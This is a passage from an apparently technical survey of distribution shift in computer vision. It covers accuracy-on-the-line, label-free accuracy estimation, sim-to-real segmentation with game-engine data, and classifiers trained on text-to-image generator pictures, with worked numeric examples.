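Robustness to distortion does partly transfer to drawings. *The Many Faces of Robustness* combined two methods that distort training pictures in varied ways and lowered the mean corruption error from ResNet-50's 76.7 to 53.6. A network trained this way also got 53.2% of the renditions in ImageNet-R wrong, compared with 62.8% for a network trained on ten times as much data. Distorted textures may resemble drawings more than they resemble a chair lying on its side, so whether robustness transfers probably depends on what the two shifts have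 in common. If a classifier trained on rendered pictures does well on blurred or noisy renderings, that is therefore little assurance that it will do well on photographs.

### Exceptions to the line

The pattern doesn't hold for every shift. When *Accuracy on the Line* added random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, R² was only 0.44. A small example shows why noise can break the pattern. Suppose that one feature has an average of +2 in one class and −2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A second feature has averages of +0.2 and −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A classifier that uses the sign of either feature is right with probability Φ(2), or 97.7%. Now add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both:

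- first feature: Φ(2/√(1 + 1)) = 92.1%
- second feature: Φ(0.2/√(0.01 + 1)) = 57.9%

Two classifiers with the same source accuracy now differ by 34 points. If the noise on each feature had the same spread as the feature, both would score 92.1%. Consistent with this, R² rose to 0.93 when the noise on the CIFAR-10 images varied in the same pattern as the images.

Pretraining can also change the trend that classifiers follow. On wildlife photographs from new camera traps, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different trend from those trained only on wildlife. *DINOv3* reports a large difference of this kind between Franca and Web-DINO, two other models that learn without labels. Their accuracy was similar on ImageNet, at 84.8% and 85.9%, but was 54.5% and 69.7% on ObjectNet.

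The line bends when a test set is selected to make one classifier fail. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 network got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that networks weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while accuracy rose steeply among stronger networks. In some cases there is no usable line, such as with tissue samples from a new hospital, or with the census records discussed earlier when the relation between inputs and labels had changed.

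*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong training labels and many irrelevant features are together enough to make the correlation negative. Roughly, a network can use irrelevant features to memorise the wrong labels, and those features then cause errors when the inputs shift. Generated training sets can have both problems, so the close relation between errors on synthetic and real animal pictures may not hold for a generator that often mislabels its images.

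### Estimating accuracy without target labels

Developers often have plenty of target inputs but no labels to test with. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) estimate accuracy on such inputs from the classifier's confidence, for example the probability it gives to its chosen label. Their method, average thresholded confidence, sets a threshold so that the share of labelled source examples above it equals the classifier's accuracy on the source. The share of unlabelled target inputs above the same threshold is the estimate of target accuracy.

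In the example of daytime and night photographs, the classifier is right 98% of the time by day and 70% at night, which gives a source accuracy of 95.2%. Suppose its confidence is above the threshold for 98% of daytime photographs and 70% of night ones. Then it is above the threshold for 95.2% of source photographs, as required. On the target, the share is 0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 70% = 75.6%, which equals the true accuracy. But if the classifier is equally confident by day and at night, the share is 95.2% for both kinds of photograph, so the estimate for the target is also 95.2%, which is 19.6 points too high.

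Across several datasets and kinds of shift, including ImageNet, Garg and colleagues' estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But the method works only if the classifier's confidence falls along with its accuracy, and a classifier that has learned a false cue from synthetic data may be confident whenever that cue appears.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses several classifiers instead of one. Two classifiers agree on an input if they give it the same label, so agreement can be measured without knowing the correct labels. When accuracies lie on a line, the agreement rates of pairs of neural networks tend to lie on a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. A developer can therefore fit a line to the agreement rates and use it to convert source accuracy into target accuracy. Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 80% of source inputs and 69% of target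 inputs, a fall of 0.34 on the Φ⁻¹ scale, and every other pair shows the same fall. A network with 90% accuracy on the source should then have about 83% on the target.

The developer should first check whether the agreement rates lie on a line. If they don't, the accuracies probably don't either, and the developer should not trust the estimate. *Agreement-on-the-Line* presents this link as an empirical regularity, which may not hold in every case. For example, networks that have all learned the same false cue could agree on real pictures and all be wrong.

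No method of this kind can detect a change in the labels, since unlabelled inputs look the same whatever their labels are. For the same reason, the estimate can be badly wrong on inputs that the source never covers, even under pure covariate shift. Labelling a small sample of target photographs takes little work and can reveal such errors. With 100 photographs chosen at random, the standard error of the measured accuracy is at most 5 points, which is small enough to expose most 20-point errors in the estimate.

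## Street scenes from game engines, tested on real roads

Accuracy can fall by more than ten points from one carefully collected set of real photographs to another, so the loss after synthetic training should be compared with the loss after training on real photographs. Researchers have made this comparison for street scenes by training the same networks on pictures from a video game and on real photographs, then testing both versions on the same real streets.

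### Labels from a video game

The usual task is semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel in a picture a class such as road, car or pedestrian. Hand labelling is slow because an annotator must trace each outline. It took about 60 minutes per picture for CamVid, a small set of real street scenes, and 90 minutes for Cityscapes, a larger one. In bad weather it can take up to 3.3 hours, according to *Structured prototype regularization for synthetic-to-real driving scene parsing* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2026).

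Richter, Vineet and colleagues (2016), in *Playing for Data*, labelled 24,966 frames from the game Grand Theft Auto V in 49 hours, or about 7 seconds each. Labelling them by hand would have taken at least 12 person-years. They had no access to the game's code, so they recorded its commands to the graphics hardware and used these to work out which 3D shape, texture and shading program had produced each pixel. Pixels that share all three form a patch, which almost always belongs to one kind of object. An annotator clicked on a patch and chose its class, and the software copied the label to matching patches in every other frame. All but 333 frames were at least 90% labelled before the annotator reached them.

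Researchers call this dataset GTA5. SYNTHIA, the other rendered dataset in most of these experiments, has 9,400 images. Richter, Hayder and Koltun later labelled more than 250,000 frames from a virtual world for *Playing for Benchmarks* (2017).

The standard score is mean intersection over union. For one class, count the pixels that both the network and the true labels give to that class, and divide by the pixels that either of them gives to it. Then average over the classes. Suppose the test pictures contain 900 road pixels and 100 pedestrian pixels, and a network labels 40 of the pedestrian pixels as road and 20 of the road pixels as pedestrian:

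- pixel accuracy: (880 + 60)/1,000 = 94%
- road: 880/(900 + 40) = 93.6%
- pedestrian: 60/(100 + 20) = 50%
- mean intersection over union: (93.6% + 50%)/2 = 71.8%

Every class counts equally, however few pixels it covers. Cityscapes has 19 classes, so a network that never recognises trains can lose up to 5.3 points.

In 2016, Richter and colleagues trained a network on CamVid's 367 real training pictures, and it scored 65.0. With game frames alone it scored 43.6, a sim-to-real gap of 21.4 points. Training on both gave 68.9. Training on the game frames plus a third of the real pictures gave 65.2, so the game could replace about two-thirds of the hand labelling.

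On KITTI, a set of real street scenes with only 100 training pictures, adding game frames raised the mean score across 11 classes from 59.0 to 61.6. Nearly all of the gain came from pedestrians, whose score rose from 1.0 to 29.7, while the other ten classes hardly changed on average. The 100 real pictures presumably showed too few pedestrians to learn from.

### The gap on one network

The standard experiment today is to train a network on GTA5 and test it on the 500 validation photographs of Cityscapes, which also has 2,975 labelled training photographs. For this experiment, *TC-ADA* (Yan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used a network built on a mid-sized version of DINOv3, and *VFM-UDA++* (Englert and Dubbelman, 2025) used one built on a larger version of the earlier DINOv2.

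| Training data | DINOv3-B, 2026 | DINOv2-L, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Game images only | 69.8 | 71.8 |
| Game images and unlabelled real photographs | 77.1 | 79.8 |
| The same, with 46 of the photographs labelled | 80.6 | – |
| All 2,975 labelled photographs, no game images | 82.5 | 85.0 |

The sim-to-real gap is 12.7 points on one network and 13.2 on the other. Using unlabelled photographs closes about 60% of the gap on both networks. With 46 labelled photographs, the first network closes 85%. Labelling them would take 69 hours at 90 minutes each, compared with nearly 4,500 hours for the full training set. Yan and colleagues' method selects the 46 photographs carefully, but a random selection scored only about half a point lower, so most of the benefit comes from having any real labels.

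For a real-data baseline, Yan and colleagues also trained the DINOv3 network on Cityscapes and tested it on ACDC, a set of street photographs taken in adverse conditions. It scored 70.3, compared with 77.7 after training on ACDC itself. This 7.4-point gap is more than half the gap between the game and Cityscapes. The comparison is rough because the test photographs differ, but it suggests that a change of conditions between real datasets can lower the score by a large fraction of the drop caused by rendering.

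"Game images only" describes only the labelled data. DINOv2 and DINOv3 had already learned from huge collections of real pictures, and this pretraining has a large effect on scores. Englert and Dubbelman compared networks of the same size, pretrained in different ways, after adapting them all from rendered to real scenes. The network pretrained on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes scored 72.5, and the one pretrained as DINOv2 scored 79.1. The GTA5 frames have not changed since 2016, so better rendering cannot explain the rise in scores on this benchmark.

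Some of the remaining gap may come from the labels instead of the images. Englert and Dubbelman trained a network on several labelled sets of real street scenes other than Cityscapes, and it did notably worse on Cityscapes than a network trained on Cityscapes itself. They suggest that the datasets' labelling rules differ, which would be concept shift, though differences between cities and cameras could also contribute. The game's software can also label objects that a human annotator could not make out, because it identifies a surface however small or distant it is. The renderer in the earlier example similarly labelled pedestrians too dark to see.

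VisDA-2017 also tests the shift from synthetic to real images, but on whole-object classification rather than street scenes. Classifiers train on renderings of 3D models from twelve classes, seen from different angles and under different lighting, and then classify the object in a real photograph. Each picture has one label, so classifiers are scored on ordinary accuracy and don't have to outline the object.

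### Appearance and content

Rendered and real streets differ in two ways. Write s for a scene, meaning which objects it contains and where they are, and x for a picture of it. Then

P(x) = Σ P(s) P(x|s)

where the sum runs over all scenes. The appearance gap is a difference in P(x|s): the same scene has other textures, lighting and sensor noise in the game than in a photograph. The content gap is a difference in P(s), which covers what objects occur, where and how often. Better shaders can reduce the first gap but would not add a missing tram.

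Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment* describes a roadside detector that learned the game engine's single texture. The story is an example of the appearance gap, but it is only an anecdote.

Image translation provides better evidence. A translator is a network that makes rendered pictures look like photographs, so a developer can train on the translated pictures with the original labels. *A Framework for Low-Effort Training Data Generation for Urban Semantic Segmentation* (2025) compares six translators on a rendered driving dataset. Training on the untranslated pictures gave a score of 34.5 on Cityscapes, and five of the translators raised it to between 60.0 and 74.4. Translation is meant to change appearance but not layout, so appearance probably caused most of the loss on this dataset, although translators sometimes change objects too.

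The sixth translator, EnCo, appeared to have no effect, with a score of 34.3. The individual classes tell a different story:

| Class | Original pictures | After EnCo |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 71.4 | 92.9 |
| Pavement | 13.3 | 53.7 |
| Car | 51.8 | 79.3 |
| Pedestrian | 53.5 | 0.0 |
| Traffic sign | 38.5 | 0.0 |
| Traffic light | 28.1 | 0.0 |

Accuracy improved on large surfaces, but the network no longer recognized several classes of small objects. The translator probably painted over small objects but left their labels in place, so the network would have learned to label patches of wall or sky as pedestrians. If so, an attempt to reduce covariate shift introduced concept shift, and neither effect was visible in the mean score.

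The content gap is harder to measure because datasets with different content usually differ in appearance too. KITTI's pedestrians show that content can matter, since the game data helped most with a class that models could hardly learn from the real pictures. SYNTHIA is another partial example. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (Schwonberg and Gottschalk, 2025) surveys methods that use no photographs from the test datasets. The best average score it reports on three real datasets is about 68 after training on GTA5 and 55 after training on SYNTHIA. Schwonberg and Gottschalk give SYNTHIA's smaller size, different camera viewpoints and lower rendering quality as possible reasons. Viewpoint is a content difference because it affects where objects appear, but the survey cannot separate its effect from those of the other two.

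Combining rendered datasets helps with both gaps. *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?* (Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman, 2025) reports that the DINOv2-L network scored 79.7 after training on GTA5, SYNTHIA and a third rendered dataset, with no further training on real photographs. With GTA5 alone, it scored 71.8. Adding the two other rendered datasets improved the score about as much as adapting the network to unlabelled Cityscapes photographs.

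### Domain randomisation

A developer who cannot make a simulator realistic can make it varied instead. Tobin and colleagues popularised this approach, domain randomisation, in 2017 with a network that located objects for a robot arm. Tremblay and colleagues applied it to detecting cars in 2018. It works as follows:

1. List everything in the simulator that should not affect the label, such as textures, lighting, camera position and background objects.
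2. For each training image, draw every item on the list at random from a wide range, including values that look unrealistic.
3. Render the image and record its labels automatically.
4. Train on the result, and test on real photographs.

If roadsides, walls and cars all receive random textures, texture no longer predicts the class, and the network has to rely on cues that still do, such as shape and position. A real street then looks like one more variation, as long as it falls within the simulator's ranges.

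The drawback of domain randomisation is a large density ratio. Suppose real brightness is spread evenly over a range one unit wide, and the simulator draws brightness evenly from a range ten units wide that contains it. The simulator covers every real brightness, with a density ratio of 10. With three such independent factors, the ratio is 1,000, so only one rendered image in 1,000 is realistic in all three. By the guarantee for full coverage discussed earlier, a ratio of 1,000 weakens the bound on the error by a factor of √1,000, or about 32. Since few of the training images closely resemble a photograph, domain randomisation depends on the network learning the same rule across all the variations.

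It also depends on the list in the first step. A simulator with random textures and lighting but no snow still has a gap in its coverage, and so does one that always puts pedestrians on the pavement.

For street scenes, many researchers randomise the finished images instead of changing the simulator, which takes less work. PASTA, one of the methods in Schwonberg and Gottschalk's survey, breaks a picture into coarse and fine patterns and perturbs the fine ones most. MoDify swaps colour channels, and GTR applies styles from paintings, after filtering out those that are too simple or too complex to help. None of these methods moves objects in the scene, so they address only the appearance gap.

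These three methods scored 45.3, 48.8 and 43.7 on Cityscapes when they trained ResNet-101, an older network pretrained on ImageNet, on GTA5. The survey does not give the score of the same network without randomisation, so these figures don't show how much randomisation helped. Progress with ResNet-101 had nearly stopped by 2023, whereas networks built on DINOv2 score between 66 and 72 on the same test. Some of the older methods also take styles from real ImageNet photographs. Schwonberg and Gottschalk object that this gives those methods an advantage and avoids the problem of learning from rendered images alone.

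### Aligning features

Unsupervised domain adaptation combines labelled rendered images with unlabelled photographs from the place where the network will be used. Fan and colleagues divide the methods into style transfer (which includes the translators above), feature alignment and self-training.

Feature alignment tries to make a network's internal description of a picture the same for game frames and photographs. The motive is the bound discussed earlier, in which a smaller divergence between source and target lowers the limit on the target error. In its adversarial form, training alternates between two steps:

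1. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell from the features whether they came from a game frame or a photograph.
2. The main network changes its features so that the discriminator fails, while still labelling the game frames correctly.

Training ends when the discriminator's accuracy is close to chance. But Fan and colleagues point out that matching the overall distributions doesn't ensure that the classes match. Suppose a single feature describes each pixel, and half of the pixels are road and half pavement. In game frames, road has the value 0 and pavement 1. In photographs, road has the value 3 and pavement 2. Subtracting 2 from the photographs' values makes the two distributions identical, so no discriminator could separate them, yet real road pixels now have the game's value for pavement, and real pavement pixels its value for road. The correct transformation, 3 minus the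 value, produces the same overall distribution, so the discriminator's accuracy would be the same with either one.

Differences in content make this worse. If pavement covers 10% of the game's pixels and 30% of the real ones, a perfectly aligned network that is always right on game frames will label only 10% of the real pixels as pavement, and so mislabel at least 20% of all real pixels. Better alignment makes the network less able to match how often things occur in real scenes.

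To address this, Fan and colleagues compute a prototype for each class by averaging its features. They then pull each pixel's features towards the prototype of its own class and push the prototypes of different classes apart. For photographs they have to guess the labels, so they filter out uncertain pixels first.

### Training on the network's own predictions

Self-training uses guessed labels more directly. Englert and colleagues describe the simplest version in three steps:

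1. Train a network on the labelled game frames.
2. Run it on the unlabelled photographs and record the most probable class of each pixel as a pseudo-label.
3. Train a new network on the game frames with their true labels and the photographs with their pseudo-labels.

Any mistake in the second step becomes training data in the third, so current methods update the pseudo-labels throughout training. The labels come from a teacher network, whose parameters are a running average of the parameters of the student, the network being trained. After each training step the teacher keeps, for example, 99.9% of its old parameters and takes 0.1% from the student, so it averages over roughly the last 1,000 steps and changes slowly. The method also gives less weight to photographs on which the teacher is unsure. If the teacher gives its predicted class a probability above 0.968 for 70% of a photograph's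 pixels, the photograph's loss is multiplied by 0.7. Another common step is to cut objects out of game frames and paste them into photographs, so that the student sees correctly labelled objects in real surroundings.

Cheon, Balasubramanian and Rameau (2026), in *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, list the published scores of adapted networks on Cityscapes, together with scores for each class. The first rows are now history:

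| Method | From GTA5: mean | From GTA5: trains | From SYNTHIA: mean | From SYNTHIA: fences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADVENT, 2019 | 45.5 | 1.7 | 41.2 | 0.4 |
| DACS, 2021 | 52.1 | 0.0 | 48.3 | 2.9 |
| DAFormer, 2022 | 68.3 | 65.1 | 60.9 | 6.5 |
| MIC, 2023 | 75.9 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 7.8 |
| Cheon and colleagues, 2026 | 77.4 | 83.4 | 68.8 | 10.3 |

The means for SYNTHIA cover only 16 classes, so they are not directly comparable with those for GTA5.

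Much of the improvement came from better networks. In tests by Cheon and colleagues, MIC scored 63.5 on DeepLabV2, an older convolutional design, and 75.2 on the newer transformer that DAFormer introduced. That 11.7-point difference is larger than the 7.6-point difference between DACS and MIC when both run on DeepLabV2.

The columns for trains and fences show how self-training fails. DACS had a higher mean than ADVENT but never labelled a train correctly. If a network confidently mistakes trains for buses, its pseudo-labels will repeat the mistake, and more training on them will make it worse. Cheon and colleagues call this confirmation bias. To counter it, DAFormer trains more often on game frames that contain rare classes. Cheon and colleagues use a separate model to outline objects. If all the confident pixels within an outline have the same pseudo-label, the entire object receives it.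 Their method also pulls features towards class prototypes computed with DINOv3. These prototypes stay fixed during training, so the network's mistakes cannot change them.

The best fence score for any method that starts from SYNTHIA is 10.3, while the same method reaches 60.4 when it starts from GTA5. The photographs are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the rendered data. SYNTHIA's fences may look too different from real ones, or they may be labeled by a different rule. Pseudo-labels can't solve either problem, because they come from a network that learned what a fence is from SYNTHIA.

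A few labelled real photographs can make up for much of this. Englert and Dubbelman's adapted network scored 69.7 on Cityscapes after training on SYNTHIA and unlabelled photographs. Yan and colleagues also used 46 labelled photographs and reached 81.3. Their pretrained model was newer, so the labels don't account for all of the 11.6-point difference. When they used GTA5 as the synthetic data, the 46 labelled photographs and their method's other refinements together added only 3.5 points to basic self-training.

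Adaptation also helps less when the rendered data is better. Englert and colleagues found that it improved a DINOv2 network by about 8 points when the source was a single rendered dataset, but by only 2 when they used stronger synthetic data. When the source was a varied set of real photographs, adapting to another real dataset did not help. They conclude that adaptation is mainly useful as a safeguard in case the rendered images lack some of the variety of real ones.

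### When real labels are available

Rendered images help less as the number of labelled photographs grows. The table compares scores on Cityscapes with and without rendered training images. The models in rows with fewer than 2,975 labelled photographs were also trained on unlabelled ones.

| Labelled photographs | Network | Without rendered images | With rendered images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
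| 46 | DINOv2-S | 72.7 | 75.6 | +3.0 |
| 186 | DINOv2-L | 83.5 | 85 | +1.5 |
| 372 | PIDNet-S | 72.0 | 72.8 | +0.8 |
| 372 | DINOv3-L | 83.4 | 83.6 | +0.2 |
| 2,975 | DINOv3-B | 82.5 | 81.8 | −0.7 |

The second row is from Englert and colleagues, and the others are from Yan and colleagues. The training methods also differ somewhat across the middle three rows, so the individual changes are imprecise, but the trend is clear. PIDNet-S, a small network for real-time use, gained slightly more from the game data than the large network did with the same number of labels.

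Englert and colleagues used 186 labelled photographs and rendered images to match the score of a network trained on all 2,975 labels. But when Yan and colleagues trained a network with all the labels, adding GTA5 lowered its score slightly and adding SYNTHIA lowered it by 0.3 points. Adding Cityscapes to three other real datasets raised the scores there by 0.4 to 1.5 points, so extra data is not harmful in itself. Yan and colleagues attribute the loss to the large gap between rendered and real images. Conflicting labelling rules could have the same effect, because they do most harm when the network could otherwise have learned the right rule from real labels.

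These scores measure performance on ordinary streets similar to those in the training photographs. Englert and colleagues also want rendered data for rare and dangerous situations, because developers struggle to collect enough real examples of them. A network could get much better at recognizing a child running into the road at night without any visible change in its mean score on Cityscapes, so the small loss in the last row is not evidence against using rendered data for such situations.

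## Image classifiers trained on pictures from text-to-image models

Unlike a game engine, which can render only objects that someone has modelled in 3D, a text-to-image generator can draw almost anything a prompt describes. A developer could use one to make training pictures for all 1,000 ImageNet classes without collecting any photographs. Generated pictures have become much more realistic since 2022, but the classifiers trained on them have not improved to match. Those trained on pictures made with the simplest prompts have become worse at recognising photographs.

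### Early results with Stable Diffusion and Imagen

Sariyildiz and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, with as many pictures in each class as ImageNet has photographs. The network labelled 42.9% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's training photographs.

Accuracy depended heavily on the guidance scale, which controls how closely the generator follows the prompt. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps. At each step it estimates the noise once with the prompt (c) and once without it (u), then uses u + g(c − u), where g is the guidance scale. A high g gives clear, typical pictures of the class, but they look alike. On a subset of 100 classes, with only the class name as the prompt, lowering g from the default of 7.5 to 2 raised accuracy from 43.1% to 63.5%. Adding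 a dictionary definition to each prompt and generating fifty times as many pictures raised it to 73.3%, compared with 87.4% for training on real photographs.

These scores understate what the networks had learned, because the features carried over to photographs much better than the class boundaries did. When Sariyildiz and colleagues kept their best network fixed and trained only a new final layer on real ImageNet photographs, accuracy was 70.4%. On ten other datasets, the same procedure gave an average of 68.4%, compared with 65.7% for the standard ResNet-50. These results support pretraining on generated pictures, but a developer would still need labelled photographs to train the final layer.

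Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, came closer to the accuracy of training on real photographs by fine-tuning Google's Imagen generator on ImageNet's training photographs. A ResNet-50 trained on 1.2 million of the generated pictures scored 69.2%, compared with 73.1% for one trained on the photographs. With larger networks and more elaborate training, the difference was 6 to 8 points. Because the generator had learned from the photographs it was replacing, a developer without photographs can't tell from this result what accuracy to expect.

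Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, tried 54 combinations of generator, prompt and guidance scale. The loss on real photographs fell roughly as D^(−k), where D is the number of generated pictures. Halving the loss takes about 10 times as many pictures if k is 0.3, but about 1,000 times as many if k is 0.1. Training on real photographs gave a larger k than training on even the best generated set. Beyond 4 million pictures the gains slowed further, possibly because the network was too small.

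However, accuracy improved faster with more generated pictures than with more photographs for classes that the generators drew especially well. Classifiers trained on large generated sets could also be more accurate than those trained on photographs when the test pictures were sketches or other renditions. Fan and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was the generators' inability to draw certain classes, which would mean that better generators should have helped.

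### Thirteen generators, 2022 to 2025

In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) picked 200 ImageNet classes at random and generated 500 pictures per class with each of thirteen text-to-image models. They trained a ResNet-50 on each model's 100,000 pictures and tested it on real photographs of the same classes and on new pictures from the same model. The scores below are for prompts that contained only the class name.

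| Training pictures | Year | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on the generator's own pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 30.5% | 51.6% |
| SDXL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| SDXL-Turbo | 2023 | 10.3% | 99.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 2024 | 38.9% | 94.6% |
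| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 28.2% | 77.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 2024 | 15.0% | 97.6% |
| Sana | 2024 | 22.1% | 97.3% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Flux-schnell | 2024 | 16.1% | 94.4% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

Accuracy on real photographs tends to be lower with newer generators, but Stable Diffusion 3.0 did better than every generator from 2023, and Lumina 2.0 did better than Sana and both versions of Flux. The two Turbo models and Flux-schnell are distilled, meaning their developers trained them to finish a picture in a few steps. Each did worse than the model it came from. Without these three, average accuracy is 45.5% for 2022, 30.5% for 2023, 29.6% for 2024 and 17.3% for 2025. Only one of the remaining generators dates from 2022 and only two from 2025, so the size of the decline depends heavily on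 Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Qwen-Image.

The settings may also have favoured the older models. Adamkiewicz and colleagues used a guidance scale of 2 throughout, which had worked well for Sariyildiz and colleagues with an early version of Stable Diffusion. Fan and colleagues had found that the best range for the guidance scale differs between generators, so tuning it for each one might have produced a smaller decline. Other kinds of network trained on the same pictures also showed the decline. On a segmentation task, the mean intersection over union was 75.2 after training on real photographs, 49.3 on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 12.6 on pictures from Qwen-Image.

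A developer who chose a generator by how well classifiers scored on its own pictures would have picked SDXL-Turbo, which came second to last on real photographs. Comparing generators by these scores favors the ones whose pictures are easiest to classify. Synthetic error did predict real error in the earlier experiment with generated animal pictures, but that experiment compared networks trained on pictures from the same generator.

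### Classes that are too easy to separate

A small example shows how a classifier can score almost perfectly on generated pictures and badly on photographs. Suppose that one feature describes each picture. Real cougars are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and real lions from 10 to 20, so the correct boundary is at 10. The generator draws cougars only between 1 and 2 and lions only between 11 and 12. A classifier trained on its pictures might put the boundary halfway between the two groups, at 6.5. If there are equally many cougars and lions, then

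- trained on generated, tested on generated: 100% correct
- trained on real, tested on generated: 100% correct
- trained on generated, tested on real: 82.5% correct, because 35% of real cougars lie above 6.5

Every generated picture has the right label, so this is pure covariate shift.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues found the same asymmetry. With class-name prompts, classifiers trained on photographs did comparatively well on generated pictures, but those trained on generated pictures did badly on photographs. The first result also helps to distinguish covariate shift from wrong labels, such as when Stable Diffusion generated butterflies for the papillon dog breed. If wrong labels caused most of the loss, a classifier trained on photographs should have disagreed with the labels of most generated pictures.

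For *GenSyn10*, Khan, Anwar and Hassan (2026) made 60,000 small pictures of the ten CIFAR-10 classes with newer generators: FLUX.2, HunyuanImage 3.0 and a later version of Qwen-Image. Seventeen networks trained on real CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 94.9% on real test pictures and 89.8% on generated ones. After further training on the generated pictures, all but one network scored above 98% on generated pictures, while average accuracy on real pictures fell to 75.7%. A ResNet-50 dropped from 93.7% to 52.0% on real pictures, and only one network, a vision transformer, didn't get worse. Some of this loss is probably ordinary forgetting, which can follow any further training on different data. But the prompts varied the subtype, scene, viewpoint and lighting, so prompting with bare class names can't be the only reason that generated pictures are poor training data.

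### Density and coverage

Adamkiewicz and colleagues used two metrics that Naeem and colleagues introduced in 2020 to measure how narrow the generated sets were. Both compare pictures by features from a pretrained network, in this case CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. Each real picture gets a neighbourhood that extends to its k-th nearest real picture.

- **Density** is the average number of real neighbourhoods that a generated picture falls into, divided by k. It can exceed 1.
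- **Coverage** is the share of real pictures with at least one generated picture in their neighbourhood.

Suppose that the real pictures lie at 0, 2, 10 and 12 on a line and that k is 1, so that each neighbourhood reaches 2 units in both directions. Four generated pictures could then give the following results:

| Positions of the generated pictures | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| −1, 3, 9, 13 | 1 | 100% |
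| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0 | 0% |

In the second row, the generator produces only one typical picture, which raises density because that picture is close to several real ones. In the third row, its pictures don't resemble any real ones.

With class-name prompts, classifiers were more accurate on photographs when their training pictures came from generators with higher coverage and lower density. Many of the poor generators had high density, so their pictures were individually realistic but repetitive. SDXL, Sana and Stable Diffusion 2.1 had low coverage and low density, which suggests their pictures were unlike the photographs. SDXL, for example, tends towards an artistic style unless the prompt asks for something else. The newer generators often put one clearly visible object in the centre, in front of a blurred or plain background.

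Generators that scored higher on two standard benchmarks of prompt-following also tended to produce worse training sets when the prompt was only a class name, possibly because developers have tuned newer generators to produce an attractive picture of exactly what the user asked for. Real test photographs of goldfish include murky ponds and fish half hidden behind plants, but the prompt "goldfish" doesn't mention these details.

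### Texture and fine detail

The generated pictures had problems besides narrow variety. Adamkiewicz and colleagues also removed certain kinds of information from both real and generated pictures. If generated pictures are unrealistic in some respect, removing that aspect from both should narrow the gap in accuracy, and keeping little besides that aspect should widen it.

They separated structure from texture by training two kinds of classifier. One was given only depth maps, which record how far away each point in a picture is and contain no colour or surface detail. The other could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's shape. The accuracy gap between training on real and synthetic data was smaller for the depth-map classifiers than for classifiers given the full pictures, and larger for the patch classifiers. Another network estimated the depth maps and may also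 have smoothed away some errors in structure.

Another test separated pictures into low frequencies (gradual changes in brightness and colour) and high frequencies (fine detail such as fur, grain and sharp edges). Results with only the low frequencies were close to those for full pictures, but the gap was larger with only the high frequencies. So the generators reproduced layout and broad shapes better than surface detail.

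Some of the damage to fine detail comes from compressing and decoding pictures, separately from generating them. Many generators work on a compressed version of a picture, which a decoder turns back into pixels at the end. Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real photographs through the matching encoder and decoder without generating anything, trained classifiers on the results, and tested them on unprocessed real photographs.

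| Training photographs | Full pictures | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 73.0% | 64.5% | 51.6% |
| Through Stable Diffusion 1.5's encoder and decoder | 70.5% | 63.1% | 37.6% |
| Through SDXL's | 69.7% | 62.8% | 37.1% |
| Through Flux's | 70.6% | 63.4% | 37.7% |

Compression lowered accuracy by about 14 points when the classifier could use only fine detail, but by no more than 3.3 points on full pictures. With Flux-dev, accuracy on full pictures fell by 53.7 points, of which compression accounts for only 2.4. Compression can't explain the decline over time either, because Flux's encoder and decoder did no more damage than those of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Most of the loss must come from what the generated pictures show.

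### Photographs from the generator's own training data

Even when generated pictures improve a classifier, real pictures from the generator's training data may improve it more. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* that earlier studies had often compared pictures generated for a particular task with a general collection of real ones. The generated pictures may have done better in those comparisons only because they were more relevant to the task.

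To make a fairer comparison, they used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and LAION-2B, its training set of about two billion captioned pictures. For each task, they generated one set of pictures of the classes and retrieved a set of real ones from LAION-2B, by searching captions for the class name or comparing CLIP features. They filtered both sets the same way, keeping the 30% of pictures in each class that best matched the class name. They then used each set to fine-tune a CLIP model pretrained on LAION-2B.

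The difference between generated and retrieved pictures was largest in telling aircraft models apart. Accuracy was 64.9% without fine-tuning, 68.7% after fine-tuning on 139,000 generated pictures, and 82.7% after fine-tuning on the same number of retrieved ones. Generating more pictures raised the largest gain to 7.1 points, less than half the 17.8-point gain from retrieved ones. Across five tasks, retrieved pictures always did at least as well as generated ones. On ImageNet, fine-tuning on generated pictures sometimes lowered accuracy.

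Geng and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy partly to blurring and other artefacts, and partly to errors in details such as those that distinguish one aircraft model from another. These errors are a labelling problem as well as a shift in the inputs, because a picture labelled as one aircraft model may show features of another or of none.

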